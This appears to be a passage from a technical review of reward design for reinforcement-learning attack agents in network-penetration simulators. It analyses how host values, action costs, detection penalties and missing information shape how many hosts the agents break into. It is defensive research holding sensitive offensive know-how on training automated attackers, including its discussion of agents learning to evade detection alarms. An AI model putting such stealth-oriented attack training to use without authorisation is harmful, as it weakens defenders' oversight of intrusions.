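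Designers can make learning easier without rewarding extra break-ins. In their NASimJax study, Simon and colleagues gave a reward of 50 for a sensitive host and 1 for each host discovered, and they list no separate reward for taking an ordinary host. Agents with a memory that trained on randomly generated, densely connected networks of 26 hosts solved only about 19% of the test networks, which ranged from sparse to dense. Choosing the training networks differently, by returning to those from which agents still had much to learn, raised this to more than 90% under the same reward. The learning problem is still real, since the two standard methods trained on random networks solved only about 15% and 37% of 40-host networks. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that these success rates don't capture the quality of the attack path, so a successful agent may have taken many more hosts than it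 needed.

Their discovery reward is also a milder way to encourage searching. If a subnet scan requires root access, as in their earlier networks, an agent loses at least 7 points by exploiting a side host, escalating its privileges and scanning from there. The scan would have to find eight new hosts for the agent to gain more points than it lost, while scanning from a host already on the route loses only 1 point.

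The other reason is coverage, since an organisation that repairs only the first route an attacker finds may leave others open. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024) trained attackers on networks of different sizes and layouts to help defenders plan. An attacker that stopped at one target would be of little use for this. On layouts they had not been trained on, the agents found about 80% of the attack paths within 1,500 steps.

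Much of this argument depends on where the attacker runs. In a simulated copy of the network, an extra compromise harms nobody, and a wide sweep gives the defenders more information. On the live network, extra break-ins carry risks, so a tester who wants broad coverage could run an objective-only attacker several times with a different target each time. Together, the runs might touch as many hosts as a sweep, but the tester would choose every target and could keep the list within the agreed scope.

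### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies only the host values while keeping the networks, action costs and learning method fixed. Simon and colleagues kept host values constant in both studies. Huang and colleagues varied the penalty for well-defended hosts, but the agent's training goal changed too. Yang and Liu's 2022 comparison of broad and deep attacks varied the whole objective rather than the value of a host.

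Under the break-even rule, a side host should become worth taking at a value of about 8, given the costs used above, a 90% success rate, root access required, one target left and γ = 0.999. To test this, a researcher could train attackers with ordinary hosts worth from 0 to 12 and count the surplus in each case. The best policy should skip these detours when the hosts are worth less than about 8 and take them when they are worth more.

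A trained agent might behave differently, because a higher host value also makes the task easier to learn. At a value of 4, for instance, an agent could break into fewer unnecessary hosts than at 0 because it had learned the route better. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need networks small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and could then compare each agent's break-ins with that policy's under the same reward.

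## Do action costs make an attacker break into fewer hosts?

Action costs encourage an attacker to take fewer or lower-cost actions. This often means breaking into fewer hosts, since every break-in takes at least one action. But a route's cost also depends on how often its exploits fail, so the lowest-cost route can pass through more hosts than necessary.

### A cheap route with more hosts

If an exploit works with probability p and the attacker can repeat it, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At a cost of c per attempt, the expected cost of a route is

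Σ c/p over the hosts the attacker breaks into

The table compares two routes to the same target, which both host counts include. Each attempt costs 3.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts broken into | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an exploit works | 30% | 90% |
| Expected attempts | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Expected cost | 20 | 13.3 |

Route B has a lower total action cost than route A, although it breaks into twice as many hosts. If the target is worth 100 and other hosts nothing, an attacker averages a reward of 80 by route A and 86.7 by route B, so the best policy takes route B and has a surplus of two. Raising the action cost increases route B's advantage, which doubles at 6 per attempt.

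NASim's generator can produce success rates this uneven. According to NASim's *Scenario Generation Explanation*, the generator's preset mix of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 follows the attack-complexity ratings of the top ten vulnerabilities of 2017.

Costs that arise once per host instead favor routes through fewer hosts. Suppose every host also needs a scan that costs 1 and a privilege escalation that costs 3 and works 90% of the time. Route A then costs 28.7 and route B 30.7, so the attacker prefers A, the shorter route.

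The example also relies on retries, a feature of NASim that Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) object to in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*. They argue that an exploit usually either fits the exact version of a program or doesn't, so repeating it should achieve nothing. They allowed only success probabilities of 0 and 1. Under that rule, if every usable exploit costs the same and every host needs the same number of actions, the lowest-cost route is also the one with the fewest hosts. If exploit costs differ, a route through more hosts can still cost less, since four exploits at 3 each cost less than two at 10 each.

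### Discounting as a charge for time

Discounting penalizes delay even when actions have no explicit cost. If an attacker expects a return of W, each extra step reduces that return by (1 − γ)W. With a target worth 100 and γ = 0.99, the reduction is about 1 point per step, the same as the cost of a typical scan. In NASim's example with two targets worth 1,000 each, an action costs 1 or 2, but at the same γ a step of delay early in the attack reduces the return by up to 20 points, so removing the explicit costs would hardly change the best policy.

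Discounting depends on the number of steps, so a scan reduces the return as much as an exploit does. It is no better than action costs as a measure of how many hosts the attacker breaks into. With action costs set to zero, γ = 0.99 and a target worth 100, route A has an expected return of 94.5 and route B 96.6.

Explicit action costs make a direct route easier to learn. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares a reward of 1 for reaching the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent gets there. Both favour the shortest path, but in a simple test world with a discount factor of 0.95, the gap in estimated return between the best action and the next best was 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. With the smaller gap, slight errors in the agent's estimates can easily lead it to choose a worse action.

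### Fewer actions, but the same hosts

Becker and colleagues trained attackers in a modified version of NASim, a network attack simulator. Each scan subtracted 1 from the attacker's reward, and each exploit subtracted 3. The attacker earned 100 for root access to a machine and 50 for the machine through which it entered. In scenario A, it could take over three of four machines through software flaws. In scenario B, it could take over one of two machines with an intercepted password. In scenario C, it could take over both machines, the second with a password found on the first.

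The study compared three learning methods: Q-learning, a deep Q-network (DQN), and A3C, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel. The baseline was Penbox, which follows a fixed decision tree and tries each type of action on every reachable host before moving on to the next.

| Average actions | Fewest possible | Penbox | Q-learning | A3C, trained on one scenario | A3C, trained on all three |
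|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 9 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| Scenario B | 6 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Scenario C | 6 | 23.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

Each scenario had 24 versions, each with the hosts in a different order. Q-learning solved only 14 versions of scenario B and 16 of scenario C, and its averages cover only the versions it solved. The DQN failed as soon as it had to learn two versions at once. The learned attackers mostly needed fewer actions than Penbox, but A3C trained on all three scenarios needed more in scenario A.

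These savings can't show that action costs reduce break-ins. The attacker aimed to take over as many machines as possible, so every attacker that solved a scenario took over the same number, and none of the break-ins was unnecessary. The study also had no run without action costs for comparison.

### Why agents stop scanning

In early tests on a single fixed network, Becker and colleagues found that the agents skipped scanning to increase their reward. Suppose exactly one of k possible exploits works on a host, and the attacker has no idea which. Trying them in turn costs 3(k + 1)/2 points on average, while a scan followed by the right exploit costs 1 + 3 = 4. With three candidates, guessing costs 6, so scanning saves 2 points. On a network that never changes, the agent has already learned which exploit works, so k is 1 and skipping the scan saves a point.

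The resulting policy launches exploits without scanning first. On its training network, it can go straight to the target without breaking into any hosts it doesn't need. But the same sequence run on another network attacks whatever machines have those addresses, and a successful exploit may compromise a host the attacker had no reason to enter.

Becker and colleagues therefore switched between the 24 versions of each scenario during training, so the agent could no longer tell from an address what was running there. A3C learned to solve all 24, but in scenario A it had to train on 20 of them before it could solve the rest.

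The published averages suggest that this didn't fully restore scanning. In scenario A, an attacker could earn at most 350 points before costs. A3C trained on that scenario averaged 301.9, so it lost about 48 points to 17.4 actions. Each action cost either 1 or 3, so about 15 of them must have cost 3, although three successful exploits were enough. One of the other two actions gained entry, which leaves about one scan per attack. The same calculation for A3C trained on all three scenarios gives roughly 12 actions that cost 3 and 11 that cost 1. Training on more varied scenarios may have brought scanning back, but this agent also trained for 25 times as long.

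Simon and colleagues' agent that tried exploits in sequence didn't learn to scan either, although it had trained on a new network in every episode. Each host had four possible exploits, only one of which fitted. If that exploit always worked, action costs would average 7.5 for guessing and total 5 for two scans followed by the right exploit, so the reward favoured scanning.

Another remedy is to reward scanning. The attacker in *Mind the Gap* (2024) earns 100 for gathering information about its target and 1,000 for compromising it, and loses 10 for a wrong action. It has only one host to attack. In a larger network, the same bonus could encourage break-ins, because some scans in NASim require access to the host first.

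### Rewarding impact

Koo, Moon and colleagues, in *E-NASim* (2026), combine cost and impact in one reward. Their simulator, from South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, replaces random success with explicit conditions: an attack works if the network meets its requirements and otherwise fails. At each step, the attacker receives

R = value of the action + value of its result − cost of the action

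In the study's example, a scan has a value of 2 and a cost of 1. High-impact actions have values of 5 to 13, and intrusive actions have costs of 3 to 5. Compromising a host adds 12, gaining higher privileges adds 7, and reaching a sensitive asset adds 13.

"Impact" here means usefulness to the attacker, so the reward rises with it. Even an action worth 5 that costs 5 gains 12 points if it captures a host. The agent earns a reward for each host it compromises, plus a bonus for forceful actions, and the action costs are too small to make an ordinary host unattractive.

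The DQN attackers learned both test scenarios. On a small network with two subnets, training settled at 17 steps and a return of about 112 after about 1,000 episodes. On a larger network with six subnets and 40 attack techniques, it settled at 10 steps and a return of 340 to 350 after about 4,000 episodes. A published attack sequence for the larger network compromises three hosts, including the final server.

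Koo and colleagues didn't train an attacker without action costs, so their results can't separate the effect of those costs from the effect of the network's layout. Discounting probably did more than the costs to keep the attacks short. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, delaying 100 points of future reward by one step reduced its value by 10 or 15 points, several times the cost of most actions.

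### Too low, too high, or unrelated to harm

If ordinary hosts have a value, an attacker still gains by breaking into them when the action cost is below the break-even point. If only targets have a value, any positive cost rules out pure detours in the best policy, but a small cost may change the reward too little for an agent to learn from it. In Becker and colleagues' scenario A, for example, Penbox used 41% more actions than Q-learning but earned only 3% less reward.

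If costs are too high, the best policy may be not to attack. Route B costs 13.3 on average, so an agent that can stop at no cost should not use it to reach a target worth 10. Janisch and colleagues gave their attacker an action that ends the attack, and included a network with no sensitive hosts, where the attacker should stop as soon as it recognises the network. Their test agents couldn't decide to stop and ran for 20 steps regardless. The study left open the problem of when to stop.

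In a standard NASim scenario, the attacker can't stop early. If it scans pointlessly until the 1,000-step limit, it loses 1,000 points. Without discounting, it therefore does better to attack even a target worth less than the total action cost of the route to it.

Step penalties can also interfere with learning. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) tested a range of step penalties outside security, in a small grid world. Under one of its two reward designs, many of these penalties kept the agent from learning the task.

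A large action cost can also fail to discourage needless break-ins. The attacker in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) loses 100 points when an action leaves its state unchanged and 1 point otherwise. This discourages loops and fruitless probing. But taking over a new host changes the state, so the attacker loses only 1 point for a needless break-in, compared with 100 for a harmless repeated scan.

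*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) avoids this confusion by calculating the attacker's cost and the damage to the victim separately. One problem it addresses is finding the attack that does the most expected damage within a given budget. An attack can therefore still be very damaging when the attacker's spending is limited.

### Charging more for important hosts

NASim has no direct setting for making break-ins on important hosts cost more, because it attaches costs to types of exploit and scan, so an exploit costs the same on every host. A designer can instead give a host a negative value, which works as a one-time penalty when the attacker captures it.

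In the earlier example, the attacker can reach its target through a hospital's patient-monitoring server or through two spare office computers. If every break-in takes one exploit with a cost of 3, the server route costs 6 and the office route 9, counting the target. Adding each host's importance to its cost (10 for the server, 1 for each office computer and 5 for the target) raises the server route to 21 and the office route to 16. The attacker then switches to the office route, doing less harm but breaking into one more host. A penalty based on importance can therefore increase the number of surplus hosts it breaks into, unlike a penalty on surplus hosts themselves.

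The attacker also needs some way to recognise an important host before breaking in. Otherwise it learns of the penalty only after compromising the host, and can at most avoid similar-looking hosts later.

Nobody appears to have trained attackers with penalties that rise with a host's importance and counted the hosts they broke into. Huang and colleagues varied a penalty that depended on how well defended a host was. The CybORG penalties listed in *SoK* (2026) do rise with a host's importance, but they apply to the defender. An attacker that gains whatever the defender loses therefore has a reason to attack the important hosts first.

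Even for defenders, there is little research on how large such penalties should be. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) found few systematic studies of reward size. In its test, disproportionately raising some penalties gave only a marginally better average score than the original values. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) calls the reward values in Yawning Titan, another popular simulator, arbitrary because its designers did not clearly justify their size.

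## What does an attacker learn from penalties for being detected?

A detection penalty depends on the simulated defences, unlike an action cost, which is the same whether or not the action is detected. Two otherwise identical break-ins can therefore reduce the attacker's reward by different amounts. How the penalty affects the number of hosts an attacker compromises depends on the form of the penalty and on where the defences are.

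### Five kinds of penalty

Let L be the size of a penalty and p the chance that an action sets off an alarm.

| Penalty | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed charge for exposure | −k for each action, where k depends on the action and the host |
| Chance of an alarm | −L with probability p, or −pL on average |
| Accumulating detection level | 0 until the level reaches a threshold, then −L |
| Honeypot | −L when the attacker captures the decoy |
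| Eviction | No immediate loss, but no further reward that depends on holding the host |

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, used the simplest detection penalty. Their reward is the value of a captured computer minus penalties for time and for the risk of detection. The detection penalty depends on the probability that a defender notices the action, but being noticed has no other effect in the model.

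If an alarm ends the attack, the attacker loses the return W it still expected as well as the penalty L, so the average loss is p(L + W). With p = 5%, L = 20 and W = 100, that is 6 points, compared with 1 point if the attack continues. The average loss from a detour is large while the main target is still ahead and small once the attacker has captured it, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same throughout.

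A simulator that accumulates a separate detection level for each host penalises repeated activity on that host. If it keeps a single level for the whole network instead, it penalises activity anywhere, so each extra host the agent attacks brings it closer to setting off the alarm.

Eviction removes the attacker from a host it has taken. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) reports that the defender in the second CAGE challenge can remove an attacker that lacks privileged access, or restore the host to a known state, which clears any attacker but loses the defender points. Under NASim's one-time host values, an evicted attacker keeps what it has earned and is worse off only if it still needs the host. If the reward comes every turn, the attacker loses the rewards for all the remaining turns.

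*POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) represents a defender's countermeasures with one number, the probability at each step that the defender reverses a given change to the network. Attackers that planned for these reversals did much better against an active defender than attackers that ignored them. But when the planning attackers assumed a probability above about 0.5, they became too cautious and wasted actions by repeating earlier ones.

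Those tests involved only one or two machines, so the attacker had little opportunity to take extra hosts. On a larger network, the risk of eviction could give it a reason to take them. Suppose an attacker needs a foothold for ten more steps, and the defender has a 5% chance of clearing each host at each step. A single foothold has a 60% chance of lasting all ten steps. With two, the chance that at least one lasts is 84%. If a reward of 100 depends on keeping a foothold, the second host is worth about 24 points, far more than most of these simulators deduct for an action. The surplus would then rise even under an objective-only reward.

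### Decoys

How much a honeypot's negative value deters an attacker depends on what other hosts are worth. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), the attacker gains 100 for a successful exploit, loses 80 for hitting a trap and loses 0.25 per attempt. If q is the chance that a host is a trap, and exploits on real hosts always work, attacking earns 100(1 − q) − 80q − 0.25 on average. That is positive until q reaches about 55%, so the attacker should attack even a host with a 50% chance of being a trap.

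In the honeypot study by Reti and colleagues, a target was worth 1,000, a honeypot −1,000 and an ordinary host 1. These values didn't affect the attackers' behaviour, because the attackers followed fixed scripts. One scanned the whole network before attacking, one worked through randomly chosen hosts one at a time, and one attacked without scanning the hosts first. Each combination of settings was run 100 times, and on the network with ten ordinary hosts, two honeypots cut the host-by-host attacker's win rate from 77% to 34%.

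With two honeypots, this attacker won 55% of the time when it needed one of the three targets, but only 5% when it needed all three. Taking hosts in random order would give 60% and 10%. The results therefore measure how often a fixed routine runs into a decoy, which is useful for deciding how many decoys to install, but they can't show what an attacker learns from a penalty.

The same limit applies to the study's other defence, which changed the hosts' network addresses at regular intervals. At the shortest interval, the attacker that scanned everything first never won, because the addresses changed before it began to attack, though a learning attacker might have adjusted. *GAIL-PT* trained learning attackers on small NASim networks with and without a honeypot, but it aimed to reach the sensitive hosts in the fewest operations and did not measure needless break-ins.

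Schwartz and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to avoid honeypots only if it has some chance of identifying them. But an agent that can't identify them may make fewer needless break-ins. If one in twenty hosts off the route is a decoy with a value of −1,000, and the agent can't tell which, attacking any of those hosts carries an average penalty of 50, which outweighs an ordinary host value of 5 or 10. An agent that recognises the decoys will avoid them and still gain as much as before from attacking the ordinary hosts.

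### Routes around the defences

Several earlier studies penalised exposure to defences on attack graphs, which map the steps by which an attacker could move through a network. In *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing*, Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021) built a graph of 955 nodes from a network of 122 hosts. They subtracted up to 1.6 from the reward wherever a firewall stood in the way, depending on the protocol it blocked. The trained attacker went around the firewalls, which lengthened its route from 62 steps to 91.

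This shows that a detection penalty can lengthen a route, but the attacker did not necessarily break into 29 more hosts. Many points on the graph represent conditions, such as the rules between two parts of the network. The attacker also earned an average reward of 3.6 per step before the firewall penalties, so the rewards from the extra steps partly offset the drawback of a longer route.

Cody, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs*, studied an attacker that had to carry stolen data out of a 26-host network. They assumed that an experienced intruder can guess from a host's services how well defended it is. Penalties ranged from 1 point for scanning a host with ordinary services to 6 points for exploiting one that handles logins. The hosts on the best route changed when all the penalties were scaled (by 0.7, 1.0 or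 1.3), but the route had three hosts each time, including the starting host.

Even the change of route may not reflect caution. The attacker facing the highest penalties scored 68.3 on its best route, and the attacker facing the lowest penalties scored 57.8. The first attacker's route would have lost fewer points under the lower penalties, so the second attacker either missed a better route or had bad luck with its exploits.

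Huang and colleagues used the same penalties but multiplied them by up to 15. The fall from six hosts to two, described earlier, occurred as the multiplier rose from 1 to 11. For the same target, the number of services discovered fell from 207 to 72, and the other two targets showed similar declines. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that exposure penalties reduce network spread. But higher penalties also shrank the attacker's goal directly, because the warm-up phase added a host to the goal only if scanning it earned a positive reward.

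The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues rewarded the attacker for every service it found, and higher penalties cancelled that reward. In the data-theft study, the best routes already had no surplus hosts to drop.

### Learning under a defence that responds

*DYNAS* extends NASimEmu with defences that react to the attacker, which the attack-graph studies lacked. The simulator keeps a detection level for each host. When a level passes its threshold, the defence may isolate the host, patch it or monitor it more closely. Sometimes scans also return wrong results, services disappear temporarily, or actions time out.

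The reward at each step is

r = (v − c) / 10

where c is the cost of the action. The value v is non-zero only when the attacker first gains root access on a sensitive host or when the detection system responds. Ordinary hosts earn nothing, so this is an objective-only reward with a detection penalty added.

Four agent designs learned under this reward. GNN (a graph neural network), Invariant and Attention are "flat", meaning they choose each action directly. The fourth, Pen-DHRL, has a manager that picks a subgoal and a worker that chooses actions to reach it. The reference scenario, Dynamic, has 83 hosts in 12 subnets, and 39 of them are sensitive hosts. Bridge changes Dynamic's parameters moderately, VarA makes exploits less reliable and raises their cost, and VarB also changes the layout.

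The first training regime had defences on from the start. The second, staged training, had them off for the first 30% of training, mild for the next 30% and stronger for the rest. The third had them off throughout. The tests ran with defences on and a limit of 400 steps. The table shows the results on Dynamic.

| Sensitive hosts captured (return) | Defences from the start | Staged | Defences off in training |
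|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-DHRL | 29.6 (217) | 30.4 (249) | 27.8 (200) |
| GNN | 1.0 (−30) | 28.5 (254) | 30.6 (91) |
| Invariant | 2.2 (−560) | 29.8 (263) | 30.9 (67) |
| Attention | 1.1 (−523) | 27.4 (253) | 26.9 (205) |

In all four scenarios, the flat agents that faced defences from the start captured between 0 and 2.24 sensitive hosts and had negative returns. Staged training increased their captures by about 9 to 28 hosts. Pen-DHRL had positive returns in every scenario even without staged training, which increased its captures by fewer than six hosts.

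*DYNAS* attributes the flat agents' failure to the heavy penalties they incur before reaching any sensitive host, which favour ending the attack early over exploring. The episode lengths don't fit this explanation well, because the flat agents ran for 387 to 400 of the 400 steps. An agent that ended the attack at once would have scored about 0, well above what they scored, so they hadn't even learned to stop early. On VarA, GNN captured nothing and lost 0.10 per step, or 1 point before the division by ten, which would fit an agent repeating a harmless action with a small penalty until time ran out.

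Staging also delayed the scan errors, missing services and timeouts, so its benefit can't be credited to the detection penalty alone.

The last column of the table shows the effect of training without the defences. On Dynamic, GNN and Invariant captured slightly more of the sensitive hosts this way than after staged training, but they took about 350 steps, compared with 117 and 139, and their returns were much lower. On this network, training under the penalty taught them to capture about as many targets in fewer steps. On VarA and VarB it also increased their captures, for example from 10.5 to 18.5 for GNN on VarA. The study doesn't report the number of alarms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from setting off fewer of them.

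### Does the agent need to see its detection level?

*DYNAS* claims that an agent cannot learn stealth if nothing it observes corresponds to the penalty. Its simulator therefore shows the agent each host's detection level and threshold, and how closely the defence is monitoring that host.

The reasoning is sound for an agent without memory. Suppose the same scan is safe at a low detection level and sets off an alarm at a high one. An agent that can't see the level can't tell the two situations apart, so it can learn only the average loss from scanning. If it can see the level, it can learn to scan only when the level is low.

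But that claim is too strong. An agent that remembers its own actions can estimate how much attention it has attracted, at least if the detection system is fairly regular. Even without memory, an agent can learn that some actions lose more reward than others on average, which is all it needed to learn from the fixed penalties in the attack-graph studies. The experiments don't settle the question because no run hid the detection levels from the agents. After staged training, the flat agents also matched or slightly beat Pen-DHRL's reward per step on VarA, and in most cases on VarB, although only Pen-DHRL has a manager built to use those levels.

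An attacker also does not usually have access to the defender's own readings. *DYNAS* justifies this access by pointing to authorised tests, in which the client may grant it to measure detection as well as compromise.

### What the returns and host counts leave out

The study counts only sensitive hosts, so it can't show whether alarms reduced needless compromise. Dynamic has 44 ordinary hosts, and an agent that captured 30 sensitive hosts would get the same capture score whether it broke into a few of the ordinary ones or nearly all of them.

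The returns also need careful interpretation, because the return per captured host differs between settings. On Dynamic, with defences off in both training and testing, Pen-DHRL captured 36.1 sensitive hosts for a return of 49, or 1.4 points per host. After staged training, it captured 30.4 with defences on for a return of 249, or 8.2 points per host. VarA shows a similar gap, with 1.3 points per host without defences and 6.8 with them.

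A defence that penalises the attacker shouldn't make each capture more rewarding. If host values were the same in both tests, the undefended agent must have lost at least 24 more points per action than the defended one, before the division by ten. More likely, the tests used different host values or costs. The published rule also doesn't give the sign of the alarm term, so the term might add points instead of subtracting them. Until someone checks the scenario files and code, the two sets of returns shouldn't be compared. *NetForge RL* (2026), a paper on a cyber-defence simulator, warns that raw rewards are not comparable across scenarios with different scales, and provides rewards scaled to between −1 and 1 for such comparisons.

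### Why detection is a poor stand-in for harm

A detection penalty depends on where the sensors are, while the harm from an attack depends on what the attacker does to a machine and who relies on it. In the earlier hospital example, the agent loses 6 points on the route through the patient-monitoring server and 9 on the route through two office computers. Suppose each break-in on a monitored machine also has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that subtracts 50 points, for an average penalty of 5.

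| Machines monitored | Server route | Office route | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | Server |
| Office computers | 6 | 19 | Server |
| Server | 11 | 9 | Office |

If the defenders monitor only the office computers, the penalty strengthens the attacker's preference for the route that could hurt patients. If they monitor only the server, the penalty moves the attacker to the less harmful route, though the attacker then compromises one more host. The penalty is the same size in both cases, and neither result depends on how much harm each route could do.

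An attacker gets no detection penalty for breaking into an unmonitored host, even one that has nothing to do with its goal. If ordinary hosts also carry a reward, the attacker avoids only the monitored ones and still breaks into the rest. A scan may set off an alarm and incur a large penalty even though it doesn't break into any host.

The penalty would work better if every break-in were equally likely to raise an alarm, because it would then reduce the expected reward for each host by pL and make surplus hosts less attractive. But defences are rarely that uniform. Cody and colleagues based their penalties on the assumption that firewalls and internet-facing services are monitored more than other parts of a network.

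An alarm can also prevent harm, since a defender who notices an intrusion can isolate the host and stop the attack. An agent trained to avoid alarms learns to avoid that intervention, which makes it harder to supervise if it strays from its route. A designer concerned about needless break-ins could penalize or limit the break-ins themselves, whether or not anyone noticed them.

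## What happens when the attacker does not know which host matters?

An objective-only reward keeps an attacker on the route to its target only if the attacker knows which host is the target. Otherwise it has to search, and in several of these simulators, searching means breaking into hosts. Breaking into the wrong host earns no reward and incurs a small penalty, but the best policy still does it because that host might have been the target.

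In the emulator of NASimEmu, the simulator from Janisch and colleagues, sensitive data is a file that any user of a machine can see but only an administrator can read. An attacker with user access can therefore tell whether a host matters, and it needs root access only where it finds the file.

### The arithmetic of a blind search

Suppose an attacker can reach nine hosts, exactly one of which is the target, and cannot tell them apart from outside. The target is equally likely to come anywhere in the order the attacker tries them, so finding it takes (9 + 1)/2 = 5 break-ins on average. Four of those five are needless in hindsight, but the attacker could not have known to skip them, because each host could have been the target. If a scan revealed the target, the attacker would need to enter only that host.

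With k targets among n hosts, the attacker enters k(n + 1)/(k + 1) hosts on average to reach them all. For two targets among nine hosts, the average is 6.7 hosts.

Higher action costs don't shorten this search. Suppose the target is worth 100 and each break-in takes one action that costs 3 and always works. The attacker enters five hosts on average, so the search costs 15 on average, for a return of 85. At a cost of 10, the attacker still enters five hosts on average, but the return falls to 50. Above 20, the best policy is not to start. Whatever the cost, starting and then giving up partway is never the best policy, because every empty host makes the remaining ones more likely to hold the target. The chance that the next host holds it rises from 1/9 at the start to 1/2 when two are left.

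The number of compromises a study records depends heavily on how it defines compromise. If it counts only hosts with root access, it records one for the whole search, because the attacker needed no more than user access on the other four.

### Knowing when to stop

The attacker in this example knew that there was exactly one target. NASim gives an agent similar knowledge indirectly, because the episode ends when the agent has captured every sensitive host. While the episode continues, at least one target must be left. Since version 0.10.0, released in July 2022, NASim has also sent separate signals for reaching the goal and for running out of steps, according to Schwartz's release notes.

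In NASimEmu, an episode ends only when the agent chooses to end it, because a real attacker can't know when it has found everything. The agent doesn't know how many hosts there are or how many are sensitive. It also can't assume that every sensitive host is reachable, since some generated networks contain one that isn't.

The table shows how much this matters on the nine-host network with one target, assuming that the attacker can continue after finding the target and that the per-compromise reward gives 5 for an ordinary host.

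| What the attacker knows | Hosts entered, objective-only reward | Hosts entered, per-compromise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Which host is the target | 1 | 9 |
| That there is one target, but not which host | 5 on average | 9 |
| Neither the number of targets nor their location | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. The attacker with the objective-only reward enters all nine hosts as long as each has a better than 3% chance of being sensitive, because a 3% chance of 100 points equals the 3-point penalty for a break-in. If each host independently has a 5% chance, every break-in gains 2 points on average, whatever the attacker found on earlier hosts, so the attacker works through the whole network. About 63% of such networks contain no sensitive host, and every break-in on them is needless.

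An attacker has a reason to stop partway only if its findings lower the chances of success on the remaining hosts. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) give a similar example in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, with two exploits for one machine. Compromising the machine earns 100 points, and each attempt subtracts 10. At one point the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it gains 20 − 10 = 10 points on average. But the same protective setting blocks both exploits. If the first has already failed, that setting is probably on, and the second has only about a 5% chance of working. Trying it would then lose 5 points on average, so the best policy chooses the "terminate" action, which scores 0.

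The same reasoning applies to a search if neighbouring hosts tend to be alike. An attacker that finds nothing on one staff computer then has some reason to expect nothing on the others in that subnet. Hosts in the same subnet tend to be alike in NASimEmu's networks because each subnet has its own probability of containing sensitive hosts.

In an authorised test, a client who knows where its customer records are can avoid much of the problem simply by naming the server, which moves the attacker from the last row of the table to the first. The attacker still has to search when the client doesn't know where its sensitive data is, or wants to find out whether an outsider could locate it.

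### Twenty steps in NASimEmu

Janisch and colleagues limited each episode to 20 steps, which restricts how far an agent can spread through the network whatever the reward is. If each host takes one scan and one exploit, for example, an agent can enter at most ten. On their network without sensitive hosts, an agent doesn't need to break into any host, so every break-in counts as surplus. An agent that couldn't stop could still have used its steps on harmless scans, but the study reported average reward per step, not the number of hosts taken.

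The networks do contain one clue to which hosts matter. MySQL, a common database program, runs on every sensitive host and on some ordinary ones. An agent that scans a host to choose an exploit also learns from that scan whether the host runs MySQL. In one published simulation run, a trained agent scanned the hosts of a subnet one after another and broke into those that ran MySQL.

A second run, on virtual machines, went less well. The agent took over the public server and found two subnets behind it. It scanned a host in one subnet, broke in and found nothing, then moved to a host in the other subnet that ran MySQL and recovered the sensitive file. It had entered three hosts when two would have been enough. An agent that knew only its training networks could have foreseen that the extra break-in would be wasted, because the scan had shown no MySQL on that host, so it couldn't be sensitive,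 and in training those staff machines had never led anywhere else. The agent had root access only on the last host, so counting root compromises would not have revealed the mistake.

The agent also used seven of the 18 actions in the published log for process scans, which return nothing in NASimEmu. Everything it learned from scanning came from three service scans and one subnet scan.

To test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar networks, Janisch and colleagues' main experiment trained them on small networks and tested them on medium-sized ones with different layouts, then did the reverse. It compared a standard neural network, which had 77,294 adjustable parameters and a fixed place for each of up to 30 hosts, with a smaller design. The smaller design applied the same 4,684 parameters to every host in turn, so it could handle a network of any size. NASimEmu shuffles the host and subnet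 numbers in every episode, which keeps agents from memorising addresses. The two designs did about equally well on the training networks, but the smaller one earned more reward on the unfamiliar networks in both cases.

The test networks also show the risk of learning too well which hosts to ignore. The staff subnet was always a dead end in training, so breaking into it was needless, but in the test networks it led to a database subnet with many sensitive hosts. An agent that had learned never to touch staff machines would have made no needless break-ins in training, but would have missed the most valuable part of the test networks. Agents of both designs were unable to remember that they had scanned a subnet and found nothing new, which made it harder to tell a dead end from a route they hadn't tried yet.

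### Scans that show how to get in

The 2025 evaluation by Simon and colleagues used networks of five to eight hosts in which the agent lacks a different kind of information. It can learn from scans how to break into a host, but nothing about the host's software is designed to indicate whether it is one of the two targets.

They compared five versions of PPO, tuned each with 250 trial settings, and trained each five times for 5 million steps.

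| Version | Record of earlier observations | Training steps before learning levelled off | Scanning by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | About 4 million | Used all types of action about equally |
| Augmented observations | Running record of everything found | About 1 million | Scanned the most, then chose a fitting exploit |
| Frame stacking | Last few observations | About 4 million | Scanned a little and mostly tried exploits in turn |
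| LSTM | Learned, compressed memory | About 4 million | Scanned, but used its findings poorly |
| Transformer-XL | Learned attention to past observations | About 2 million | Did not scan |

The LSTM version needed almost twice as many steps as the leading versions to capture both targets. But these results measure how efficiently an agent gets into a host, not how well it chooses one. Getting root access on all eight hosts takes 16 successful actions. The three fastest versions took about that many steps per episode, so step counts alone can't show whether they entered three hosts or most of the network.

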